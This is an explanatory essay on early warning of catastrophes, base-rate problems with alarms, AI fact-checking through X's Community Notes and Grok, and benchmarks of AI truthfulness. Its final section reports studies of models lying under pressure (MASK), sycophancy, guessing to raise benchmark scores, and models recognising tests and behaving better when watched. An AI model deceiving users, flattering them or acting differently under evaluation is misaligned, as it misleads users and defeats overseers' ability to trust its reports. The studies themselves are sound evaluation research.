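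An earlier warning would have been difficult. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* describes a search of old news reports that found 11 about pneumonia between October and December 2019, against 12 in the same months of 2018, so a program looking for a rise in reports would have detected nothing. One of the 11 described a serious unexplained pneumonia in November in Hubei, Wuhan's province, but its importance would have been hard to recognize at the time. ProMED carried 371 reports of undiagnosed disease between 2007 and 2018, and Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues (2020), in *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, found that only 34% ever received a diagnosis.

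BlueDot's developers also tested their method on a full year of outbreaks. University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* reports that the World Health Organization identified 37 outbreaks between July 2017 and June 2018, online media covered 33 of them, and the system flagged 31. That is 84% of the total, and a system that reads only the news could not have found the four that the media missed. The usefulness of such a system also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

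### Early warning of armed conflict

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It learns from past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023.

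These results are hard to interpret without a comparison, because wars tend to continue, so copying the previous year's list might work almost as well. In an earlier contest that the VIEWS team ran, a formula that always predicted no change beat most entrants on common measures of accuracy. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that even very sophisticated models tend not to predict fighting that starts in previously peaceful places, which is when a warning would be most useful.

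The data make such surprises likely. In 87% of country-months (one country in one month), nobody dies in the kinds of conflict the team tracks, so the most likely number of deaths is nearly always zero. The average can also hide the danger, because a 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the second should worry a government. For their next contest, Hegre and colleagues therefore asked entrants how likely each possible death toll was. Entrants could then report a small risk of a large war, though at least one entry extrapolated from each country's own past deaths and so could not predict an outbreak.

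Forecasters also have to choose how far ahead to look. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares a rival model with VIEWS, uses six months, because three may be too short for anyone to act on a warning and twelve is probably too long for this kind of prediction to be reliable.

In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the VIEWS team writes that the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts but rarely reveal how. The team therefore gets little feedback on which warnings were useful.

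### A weekly watch for global catastrophes

Sentinel, a small team of forecasters and researchers, looks for signs of any large catastrophe, particularly the more speculative kinds. Each week it collects millions of news items and uses language models for a first round of sorting. Its forecasters then assess what remains and publish some probabilities.

Sentinel's 22nd roundup of 2026 led with a Russian drone that had hit an apartment building in Romania and injured two people. Romania belongs to NATO, so it is fairly clear how such a strike could lead to a much larger war. The roundup also covered an Ebola outbreak and gave a 19% chance (range 7% to 35%) that at least 10,000 deaths in Gaza and Lebanon would be attributed to Israeli military action that summer.

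All of these dangers were already in the headlines. Sentinel may still help by selecting the few items that matter and giving numerical estimates for them, but its newsletter is weak evidence that anyone can find a danger before it becomes news. Sentinel does not appear to have published a count of its successes and false alarms, which would show how well it selects items.

### Why most alarms are false

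Suppose 1 signal in 1,000 is a real danger, and a system flags 90% of the real dangers and 2% of the other signals. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real, despite these low error rates. The table shows what happens when 100,000 signals go through this system and then through a second check with the same error rates.

| | Real dangers | Harmless signals | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
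| All signals | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the first check | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| After a second, independent check | 81 | 40 | 67% |

The harmless signals are so numerous that 2% of them far outnumber the real dangers. The same result comes from multiplying odds:

Odds after a check = odds before × (share of real dangers flagged / share of harmless signals flagged)

Each check multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The odds start at 1 to 999, then rise to 45 to 999 after one check and 2,025 to 999 after two.

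The second multiplication by 45 is valid only if the two checks' errors are independent. If a second language model reads the same misleading article as the first, it will probably make the same mistake. Suppose it passes 90% of the real dangers but also passes half of the first model's false alarms. Then 81 real dangers and 999 harmless signals remain, so only 7.5% of the alarms are real.

A check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* describes a network that asks people near a suspected outbreak what is happening. In October 2020, media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, which raised fears of Ebola. Local responders confirmed the deaths, but the patients had been buried before anyone could take samples. They also reported that three more people with similar symptoms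 were alive and had tested negative for Ebola and similar viruses, results that were not in the original story.

Adding a second check also makes the system miss more real dangers. In the example, it misses 10 of the 100 after one check and 19 after two. If missing one could be disastrous, cheap precautions can begin after the first check, and the second should be used to decide which alarms to publicise or act on at great expense.

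Even two good checks are not enough for the rarest dangers. If only one signal in a million is real, the same two checks leave about 500 false alarms for every real one, and about 92% of the alarms are still false after a third check. The workload is also a problem, because a system that reads a million items a week and wrongly flags 2% of them gives its staff 20,000 false alarms to review.

### Whether models only repeat known risks

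A common objection to using language models for this work is that they learn from past text and so will list dangers people have already written about. This matters much more for a danger whose mechanism nobody has described than for a new case of a familiar kind of danger. Covid was new, but people had written about coronavirus outbreaks for years, so a scanner only had to connect a report from Wuhan with a known pattern.

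*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from research on AI. Zhou and colleagues took 25 topics that were prominent by 2024, such as large language models, and searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for lines of work that started obscure and then grew quickly. Two researchers reviewed the candidates and kept 66 as early signals. Zhou and colleagues then gave each topic to seven AI systems, told them to use only evidence from before 2024, and asked for at least ten early signals in order of confidence.

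The best system's top ten suggestions covered 18.5% of the signals on the list. Its F1 score, which combines the share of suggestions that are correct with the share of signals found, was 10.1%. That score makes the systems look worse than they are. If a topic has two signals and a system gives ten suggestions that include both, its F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 33%, even though it found every signal. Two people also reviewed 100 of the suggestions that matched nothing on the list. One judged 57% of them to be plausible early signals, and the other 49%.

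In other ways the test was too easy. It gave the systems the topic that later became important, which nobody has when looking for an unknown danger. Some of the models had also been trained on text from after 2023, so their answers may have come from that text rather than from prediction. More searching did not reliably help. One system covered 18.2% of the signals when it was limited to eight searches, but 10.4% when it had no limit.

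These results fit a narrower version of the objection. The models suggested many reasonable ideas but were bad at picking out the obscure ones that would grow. Zhou and colleagues did not give human experts the same task, so people may be just as bad at it. Nor did they test the original objection, that a model cannot describe a danger absent from its training text.

### A fair test of foresight

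In a better test, each entrant, human or AI, would submit a short, dated list of future dangers every few months, with a mechanism and a measurable early sign for each. The length limit is essential because an entrant could otherwise anticipate almost any disaster by listing a thousand dangers. Some years later, a panel that had not read the lists would choose the most harmful surprises of the period, and a second panel would judge which entries had anticipated them. If the same people did both jobs, they might remember the surprises that somebody had predicted and overlook the rest.

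The entrants should include experts working without AI and a simple formula, such as repeating last year's biggest dangers. Scoring should count false alarms as well as successes, and cover quiet periods when the right answer was that nothing unusual was coming. Organisers would also have to decide in advance how to score a warning that led people to prevent the harm, since it would otherwise look like a mistake.

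Global catastrophes are too rare for such a test, so it would have to use smaller surprises, such as disease outbreaks, industrial accidents and new kinds of crime. If one entrant anticipates 50% of these surprises and another 30%, and their successes are independent, it takes about 45 surprises for the gap to exceed the usual margin of error. At ten surprises a year, that would take more than four years, and the AI systems in the test would be long out of date by then. Organisers could keep running the old models alongside the new ones, but they would still find out which models were worth listening to only after the surprises had happened.

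## Checking public claims with AI

When someone reports a danger, other people have to decide whether to believe the report. They can make the mistake of believing a false claim or rejecting a true one. Fact-checkers could correct both mistakes, but they mostly correct the first. Language models now do much of the fact-checking on X (formerly Twitter). Users ask its AI assistant, Grok, whether posts are true, and AI systems write more than half of the corrections that appear under posts.

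### From a post to a correction

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,614 corrections on X between November 2025 and January 2026. The system follows the same steps as a human fact-checker, and each step can introduce errors.

The program starts by picking out a claim from posts supplied by X that enough users have flagged as possibly misleading. It collects the post's text, date, any images and any quoted post. A false claim that nobody flags never reaches the program. The program also took some jokes, satire and opinions literally. Among raters who found fault with a note, about 37% marked the AI's notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% for human-written notes on the same posts.

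Next, a version of Grok searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. A search can miss a key source or return several pages that repeat the same mistake. The system had no tool for tracing an image to its origin, which may be why it did little or no better than people on posts about AI-generated content.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judges whether the evidence justifies a correction. It dropped 29% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 7% because there was too little evidence. A common danger at this step is citing a genuine page that does not support the correction. The program's final checks would miss this because they cover only whether the links work, how long the note is and whether it sticks to the claim without adding opinion. X's own AI writer has a stricter check for posts with images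 or video, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. A source cited to show that a photograph is old has to contain the same photograph.

GPT-5-mini also writes the correction, but somebody still has to decide which corrections the public sees. Its notes averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for human notes, and were about two and a half school grades harder to read, so some readers may have misunderstood a correct note or skipped it. Even if each of these four steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 81% of the results would be free of errors.

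### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, users check posts through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded people could get any note they liked onto a post.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. A program predicts every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, from this formula:

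Predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program works out people's viewpoints from the pattern of who agrees with whom, without being given their politics. On X, these viewpoints closely match left and right. The program picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40.

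In a simplified example, the overall mean is 0.5, the leniency term is 0 because all raters are equally lenient, and a rater's viewpoint is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Only raters on the left like Note A, and they make up most of its raters. Everyone likes Note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
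| Share of all ratings that were helpful | 90% | 100% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shown to the public | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for raters on the left and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for those on the right. Viewpoint explains all of its ratings, so its helpfulness is 0 and it fails, although 90% approval would have been enough under the old rule. Viewpoint explains none of note B's ratings, so its helpfulness has to be 0.5 to produce a prediction of 1. The real program also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoints, so it attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint wherever it can.

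This rule keeps most notes hidden. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* cites a finding that on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note reached helpful status. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that in languages with more than 1,000 notes, about 11% of notes reached helpful status, while 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful notes. A false rumour about an outbreak could therefore go uncorrected in the language of the people closest to it.

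Notes can also disappear after the public has seen them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that this happened to 30.2% of displayed notes. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than notes on other subjects, and those on science and the economy were less likely to.

### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. X adopted that arrangement and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were soon writing 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of these notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

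The most productive AI writer belongs to X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, reports that in June 2026 this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that achieved helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. X's writer was first 60% of the time on posts where somebody else also proposed a note. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. AI probably caused much of that increase, because 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. People still matter, though, since another 30% had no AI proposal.

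Li and Bakker's outside comparison of AI and human notes uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, which weakens the claim that AI notes appeal across the political spectrum. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI usually had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings. People who rated both an AI note and a human one on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI's note in 54% of the other cases. The AI's notes were therefore slightly better on average, but the AI contributes more through the number of notes it can write.

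### Whether notes slow false posts

Miller and colleagues cite a study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that when the feature reached the whole platform, engagement fell in parallel for misleading posts and for fact-checked posts that were not misleading, so there was no additional drop attributable to the notes. The paper suggests that notes may have appeared too late, after posts had gone viral. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) also describes mixed findings, including a study in which people gained followers and likes after a note appeared on one of their posts.

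These results can all be right. Suppose half of a post's reposts happen before its note appears. A 46% cut in the rest then reduces the total by 23%. If notes appear on only 9% of the posts for which somebody proposed one, the average reduction across those posts is about 2%.

AI can already write a note in minutes, so faster models would do little to shorten the time it takes to find the post or to get people to rate the note. Posts in X's broadest feed for AI writers were typically about three hours old, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes. In the smallest feed, which contains the posts with the most user complaints, the typical age was ten hours. A note also needs roughly ten ratings before X can show it.

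### Whether corrections improve what people believe

Wojcik and colleagues tested human-written notes in a survey of 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022. People who saw a misleading post with a note that the program had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. The share who strongly disagreed was 44% with the note and 29% without it. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

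Experiments with AI corrections have had mixed results. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The same year, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported that a language model's fact-checks could make readers worse at judging headlines. Both experiments used models that are well out of date, so they are poor evidence of how often current systems make mistakes. They still suggest that the form of a correction matters. In a conversation, people can raise the evidence they find most convincing and get a response to it, whereas readers given a verdict on a headline can only decide whether to trust it.

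An AI checker that catches nearly all false headlines can still make readers less accurate if it also labels many true headlines as false. For example, a reader might correctly judge 70% of true headlines and 70% of false ones, while the checker correctly labels 90% of false headlines but only 40% of true ones, calling the rest false. If half of all headlines are true and the reader starts to follow the checker, their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, the average of 90% and 40%.

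People often doubt true claims, so a fact-checker's mistakes about them matter. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether something was true. Of the 19,042 original posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. That figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, but in a sample, verdicts from Perplexity, a rival system, matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

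Grok's accuracy by professional standards is harder to establish. Wack and Warren cite a study by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The older model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, we can't tell from the study how often Grok-3 was right.

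Community Notes doesn't help people who wrongly doubt a true post, because X's rules keep the public from seeing notes that say a post is not misleading. Contributors may still write such notes, and they wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Correcting only false claims can also have side effects. In one experiment that Wack and Warren cite, warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. In another, fact-checks and similar measures lowered belief in true information as well as false.

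### Designs for the rest of the internet

Forethought's sketches for collective epistemics propose extending these methods well beyond X, most directly by putting community notes on any web page. One AI system would write each note, and another would predict whether a large majority of readers would find it helpful, so the note could go up before many people had rated it. Forethought guesses that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length post, which is trivial if the post has thousands of readers. But the design gives up part of what makes Community Notes trustworthy, because a prediction that both sides will agree is weaker evidence than their actual agreement. The prediction is most likely to be wrong on new subjects, where there are few past ratings to learn from.

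A second tool would highlight misleading rhetoric, such as a loaded phrase or a citation that does not support the sentence it follows. Forethought estimates the cost by assuming that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and that checking a sentence takes five calls to a model at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Each hour of reading would then use 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, possibly hundreds of dollars. Forethought therefore suggests starting with authors, peer reviewers and legislative staff, whose documents matter more or reach more people.

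Reliability tracking would use a program to compile a public figure's track record from their past statements. The program would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the person did. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Forethought expects the harder problems to be social, such as lawsuits, or unreliable people building rival trackers that flatter them.

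The tracker would also need to account for the probability given in each warning. If it treated every warning as a prediction that the disaster would happen, a scientist who correctly gave each of fifty disasters a 2% chance would typically be marked wrong 49 times, while a rival who dismissed all fifty warnings would be marked wrong only once.

Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from by following its citations back to the original data. If six newspapers report an outbreak, a reader could find out whether they had six sources or one. Of the design sketches, this may be the most useful for new risks because it doesn't require a verdict on whether the claim is true. The remaining sketch is a set of tests for AI systems' honesty and bias.

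Forethought expects most of the benefit of AI fact-checking to come from changing what people say in public. If lying reliably damaged a person's reputation, fewer people would lie, and society could more easily keep track of which actions risk a catastrophe. The tools would have to be widely used for this to work, but Forethought concedes that most people won't seek them out. It suggests building them into platforms people already use or selling them to experts.

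### The checker as an arbiter of truth

A fact-checker that millions of people trusted would give its owner a lot of power over what they believe. Supporters of Community Notes can reply that nobody at X approves a note, that raters who usually disagree have to agree on it, and that the sources, ratings and code are public.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. Li and Bakker could recalculate notes' scores because X publishes the data and the algorithm. A study of notes about Covid and vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, rated 97% of them entirely accurate. The agreement rule seems to be good at keeping out bad notes, but it also seems to exclude many good ones.

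But raters can only choose among the notes that somebody proposes, and X's own AI now proposes two-fifths of them. X has trained that system to predict what raters will like. It skips posts that seem unlikely to end up with a helpful note, discards its own drafts if they seem likely to fail, and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. Outside AI writers have a similar incentive, since X lets them submit up to 50 notes a day if their net success rate is 10% and up to 500 if it is 20%. This saves the volunteers time, but it probably also steers AI writers away from subjects on which the two sides disagree, even when one side is plainly right. Human volunteers can still write the missing notes.

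Organised groups can also interfere with ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that was rated helpful in about three hours. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals.

Both sides can also agree on something false. The 2022 version of the algorithm made this problem worse by ignoring raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional result. This filtered out careless and malicious raters, but it would also have filtered out anyone who was often right before the majority.

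The reply does not work at all for chatbots. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that displayed a note, and no panel of opposing raters approved any of those answers. Only 30% of them named or linked to a source, so most users could not easily check the evidence. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If that continues, each side could end up with its own fact-checker. When a reader worried that models might be subtly biased, Forethought replied that "we'll partly find out as we go" and that the problem may hold back some applications.

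### Disputed claims about new risks

AI checkers work best on claims that well-established sources have already settled. Li and Bakker's system outperformed human writers by the most on health and conspiracy theories, and it cited Reuters and Wikipedia more than any other sites. Li and Bakker expect people to remain better at novel situations and fast-moving events.

If someone had asked an AI checker that evening about the forum post that alerted ProMED to the outbreak in Wuhan, it should have answered that nobody knew yet whether the post was true. A note stating that no international health body had confirmed the outbreak might have been accurate, but many readers would have concluded that the story was false. Checkers therefore need a clear way to report that a claim is unconfirmed, and to recheck it when new evidence arrives.

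Fact-checking is even harder for risks that divide people politically. *Request a Note* (2025) found that among posts where users requested a note, political posts had 28.6% lower odds of getting one than other posts. If one party decides a danger is a hoax, its supporters can block notes about it, however good the evidence.

Many disputes about existential risks are not about checkable facts. For example, no search can establish whether the chance of human extinction by 2100 is closer to 1% or 6%. But if someone claims that "experts" put it at 6%, a checker can point out that this was the median of one group in the 2022 tournament and that the superforecasters' median was 1%. People who disagree about the danger could all accept that correction.

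In October 1985, the residents of Armero needed a checker to confirm that the map in their newspaper was genuine and explain what it meant for their town. On X today, a note that only confirmed the map would never be shown publicly.

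## Testing whether AI systems are truthful

If a resident of Armero could have asked a chatbot about the map, they would also have needed a reason to trust it. Outsiders usually can't see how a model arrives at an answer, but they can ask it thousands of questions and grade its answers. They first have to decide what to grade, because a system can be truthful without being honest, and honest without being well calibrated.

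### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In practice, testers treat an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when the prompt doesn't favour any answer.

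Suppose a hotel's chatbot learned from old guidebooks that the local volcano is extinct, when it is actually active. If it tells a guest that the volcano is extinct, the answer is honest but untruthful. If a rival hotel instructs the same model to scare guests away, and it answers that the volcano is active, the answer is truthful but dishonest, because it contradicts what the model learned. If only 80% of the claims the model reports with 99% confidence turn out to be true, the model is badly calibrated, even if it reports its confidence honestly.

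Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, because an honest system can still state falsehoods that it believes. If developers reward a model both for being honest and for stating a profitable falsehood, training may produce a model that believes the falsehood. A hotel near an active volcano could also do this deliberately, by keeping recent volcano reports out of its chatbot's training text so that the chatbot believes the volcano is inactive. Because no system can always be right, Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One way to check is to ask other systems the same question. If nearly all of them answer that the volcano is active, or that they don't know, the chatbot's claim was a negligent falsehood.

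But testers can grade a model's honesty even when nobody knows the truth, because they compare two of the model's own answers. To grade truthfulness, they need to know the right answer.

### Short factual questions

An early test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), asked questions that tempted models to repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was prone to these errors, claiming for example that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. At first, larger models repeated misconceptions more often. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that still larger models later did better, so a high score now mostly reflects general knowledge. The questions have also been public for five years, and newer models may have been trained on them.

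Newer tests use questions about obscure facts instead. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions with one checkable answer each. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 46%. Another test uses questions with a false premise, such as how many people died in a volcanic eruption that never happened. Mythos Preview corrected the user 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6, a much smaller improvement than on the factual questions.

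A score of 70.2% does not show whether the model answered the remaining questions wrongly or responded "I don't know". That difference could matter more than the score to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

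Kalai and colleagues trace factual errors, such as wrong birthdays, partly to a model's initial training, in which it learns to produce text like what it has read. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has rarely or never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

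Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below a fair answer that contains invented details.

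They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering gives it:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 on average. At 80% confidence it should answer, for an expected score of 0.2.

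The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and one of them guesses the other 40 and gets 10 right:

| | Abstains when it doesn't know | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Ordinary score | 60 | 70 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | 60 | −20 |

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resembled the guesser on AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that penalises confident errors. Its accuracy of 57% was the highest yet recorded on the test, but on the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 86% of the time. It therefore got about 37% of all the questions wrong, and with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer it would score −54 points per 100 questions. This score is a little unfair, because GPT-5.5 might have abstained more often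 if the questions had stated that penalty.

Testers can also ask the same questions with stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% to check whether the model answers fewer of them, but more accurately, as the threshold rises.

Guessing is provably the best way to get a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but this doesn't prove that benchmarks are the main reason models guess, since developers may also think that customers prefer confident answers. A model could learn to abstain only when a question mentions a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Web search reduces errors, but the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing useful. The penalty scheme also treats all errors alike, although a wrong birthday does far less harm than wrong advice about an eruption.

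### Contradicting itself under pressure

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests honesty by asking a model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt gives the model a realistic task in which a falsehood would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. Several other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, to establish what the model answers without pressure. For instance, when asked neutrally, a model might say that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), but deny it in the press statement. MASK counts that as a lie. It does not count a model as lying if the model evades the question or has no consistent neutral answer.

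In early 2025, the ten models in the paper's main comparison lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In an online post about the work, *The MASK Benchmark*, the team claimed only that honesty does not improve with scale.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private questions, honesty scores in October 2026 ranged from 42.4 to 96.3 out of 100. The top score on an older version, Scale AI's *MASK*, was already 96.1 in September 2025, so the test now barely distinguishes between the best models. Anthropic itself reports 95.4% for Mythos Preview and, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), 92% for Opus 4.7.

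These scores are easy to misread because the honesty score is the percentage of cases in which the model did not lie. Scale Labs reports that models dodged the question or had no clear belief in roughly 25–35% of cases. A model with a score of 96 might have answered honestly only about two-thirds of the time, and one that dodged every question would score 100. A reader of the team's post raised this objection, which the team could largely meet by publishing the shares of honest, evasive and false answers separately.

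A commenter on *AISN #49*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, made the more basic objection that MASK may measure acting rather than dishonesty, because more capable models are better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. Some of the paper's results fit this view. Llama-2-7B, an older model, became 12.2% more honest when the team added an instruction to be honest, so its earlier dishonesty may have come partly from following the prompt.

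Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies matched the test's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, so it could usually identify the false statements. This does not prove that it meant to deceive anyone. The test is useful even if "lie" is the wrong word, because false statements from a company's chatbot mislead customers who believe them, whether or not the deception was intended.

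### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Testers can measure it by objecting to the model's answers without giving a reason. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the tester then replies "I don't think so" to every answer. If the model abandons 40 right answers and corrects 15 wrong ones, its accuracy drops to 55%. A good test also includes objections backed by real evidence, because a model that never changed its mind would do perfectly on the unsupported ones.

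Another method is to ask the same question while posing as different kinds of user. Ren and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences.

Recent evidence on how common sycophancy is remains weak. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026) reports that the Beijing AI Safety Institute tested 22 leading models and found "near-universal sycophancy", which could mean the models give in nearly every time or only occasionally. Anthropic claims that Opus 4.7 is less sycophantic than earlier models. This is compatible with the Beijing result, since a model can improve and still fail the test.

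### Even treatment of political views

Political even-handedness is a different property from honesty, and Anthropic tests for the two separately in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. A tester can write pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as requests for essays for and against a higher minimum wage, and then compare the essays' quality and the number of refusals. A model could treat both sides equally by refusing both requests, but it would not be helpful.

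Equal treatment can also conflict with truthfulness. If one party wrongly denies that a volcano is active, an accurate answer will favour the other party. Even-handedness tests therefore work best for value judgements and open questions.

Other raters favor particular values instead of aiming for neutrality. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* grades models partly on historical accuracy and partly on whether they endorse democracy and human rights. In its preliminary results from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 81 points, while GPT-5.5 scored 76. Many people would want a model to have those values, but a government that rejects them could publish its own certificate with the opposite ranking.

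### Training to the test

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think benchmarks speed up progress by giving developers a target. But a developer can raise a score by training on the test's questions or close imitations of them, which may not make the model more honest outside the test.

Keeping test questions private helps prevent developers from training models on them, but a developer can see the questions once someone sends them to its model. Scale Labs therefore lists a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before. Testers can also compare a model's scores on public and private questions, since a much higher score on the public ones suggests that the model was trained on them. New questions, like those in live forecasting tournaments, are the safest, but someone has to keep writing them.

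Even a private test can be too small to catch rare falsehoods. If one in every 1,000 of a model's answers contains a serious falsehood, a test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of finding none. If a million people each asked the model one question a day, it would mislead about 1,000 of them daily. Evans and colleagues suggest that testers also search for the worst cases, and ask follow-up questions after each false answer to see whether the model corrects or defends it.

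### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. *Claude Opus 4.8*, TheZvi's review of Anthropic's report on that model, notes that the model mentioned more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did that it might be in a test. A second measure gave the opposite result, though Anthropic seems confident that this measure is wrong. Neither measure would detect a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

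Realistic questions make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. The MASK team avoided names such as "ABC Company" and prompts written by language models, since both can give a test away. Evans and colleagues propose checking real conversations as well, perhaps the first few hundred after a model's release, with the users' consent. This protects against both recognition and training to the test, but the answers can be harder to grade because nobody chose the questions with grading in mind.

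### Graders who make the same mistakes

Many tests use language models as graders because people are too slow and expensive. A grader that shares a misconception with the model it is grading will mark a wrong answer as right. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders also sometimes accept guesses that are stated confidently.

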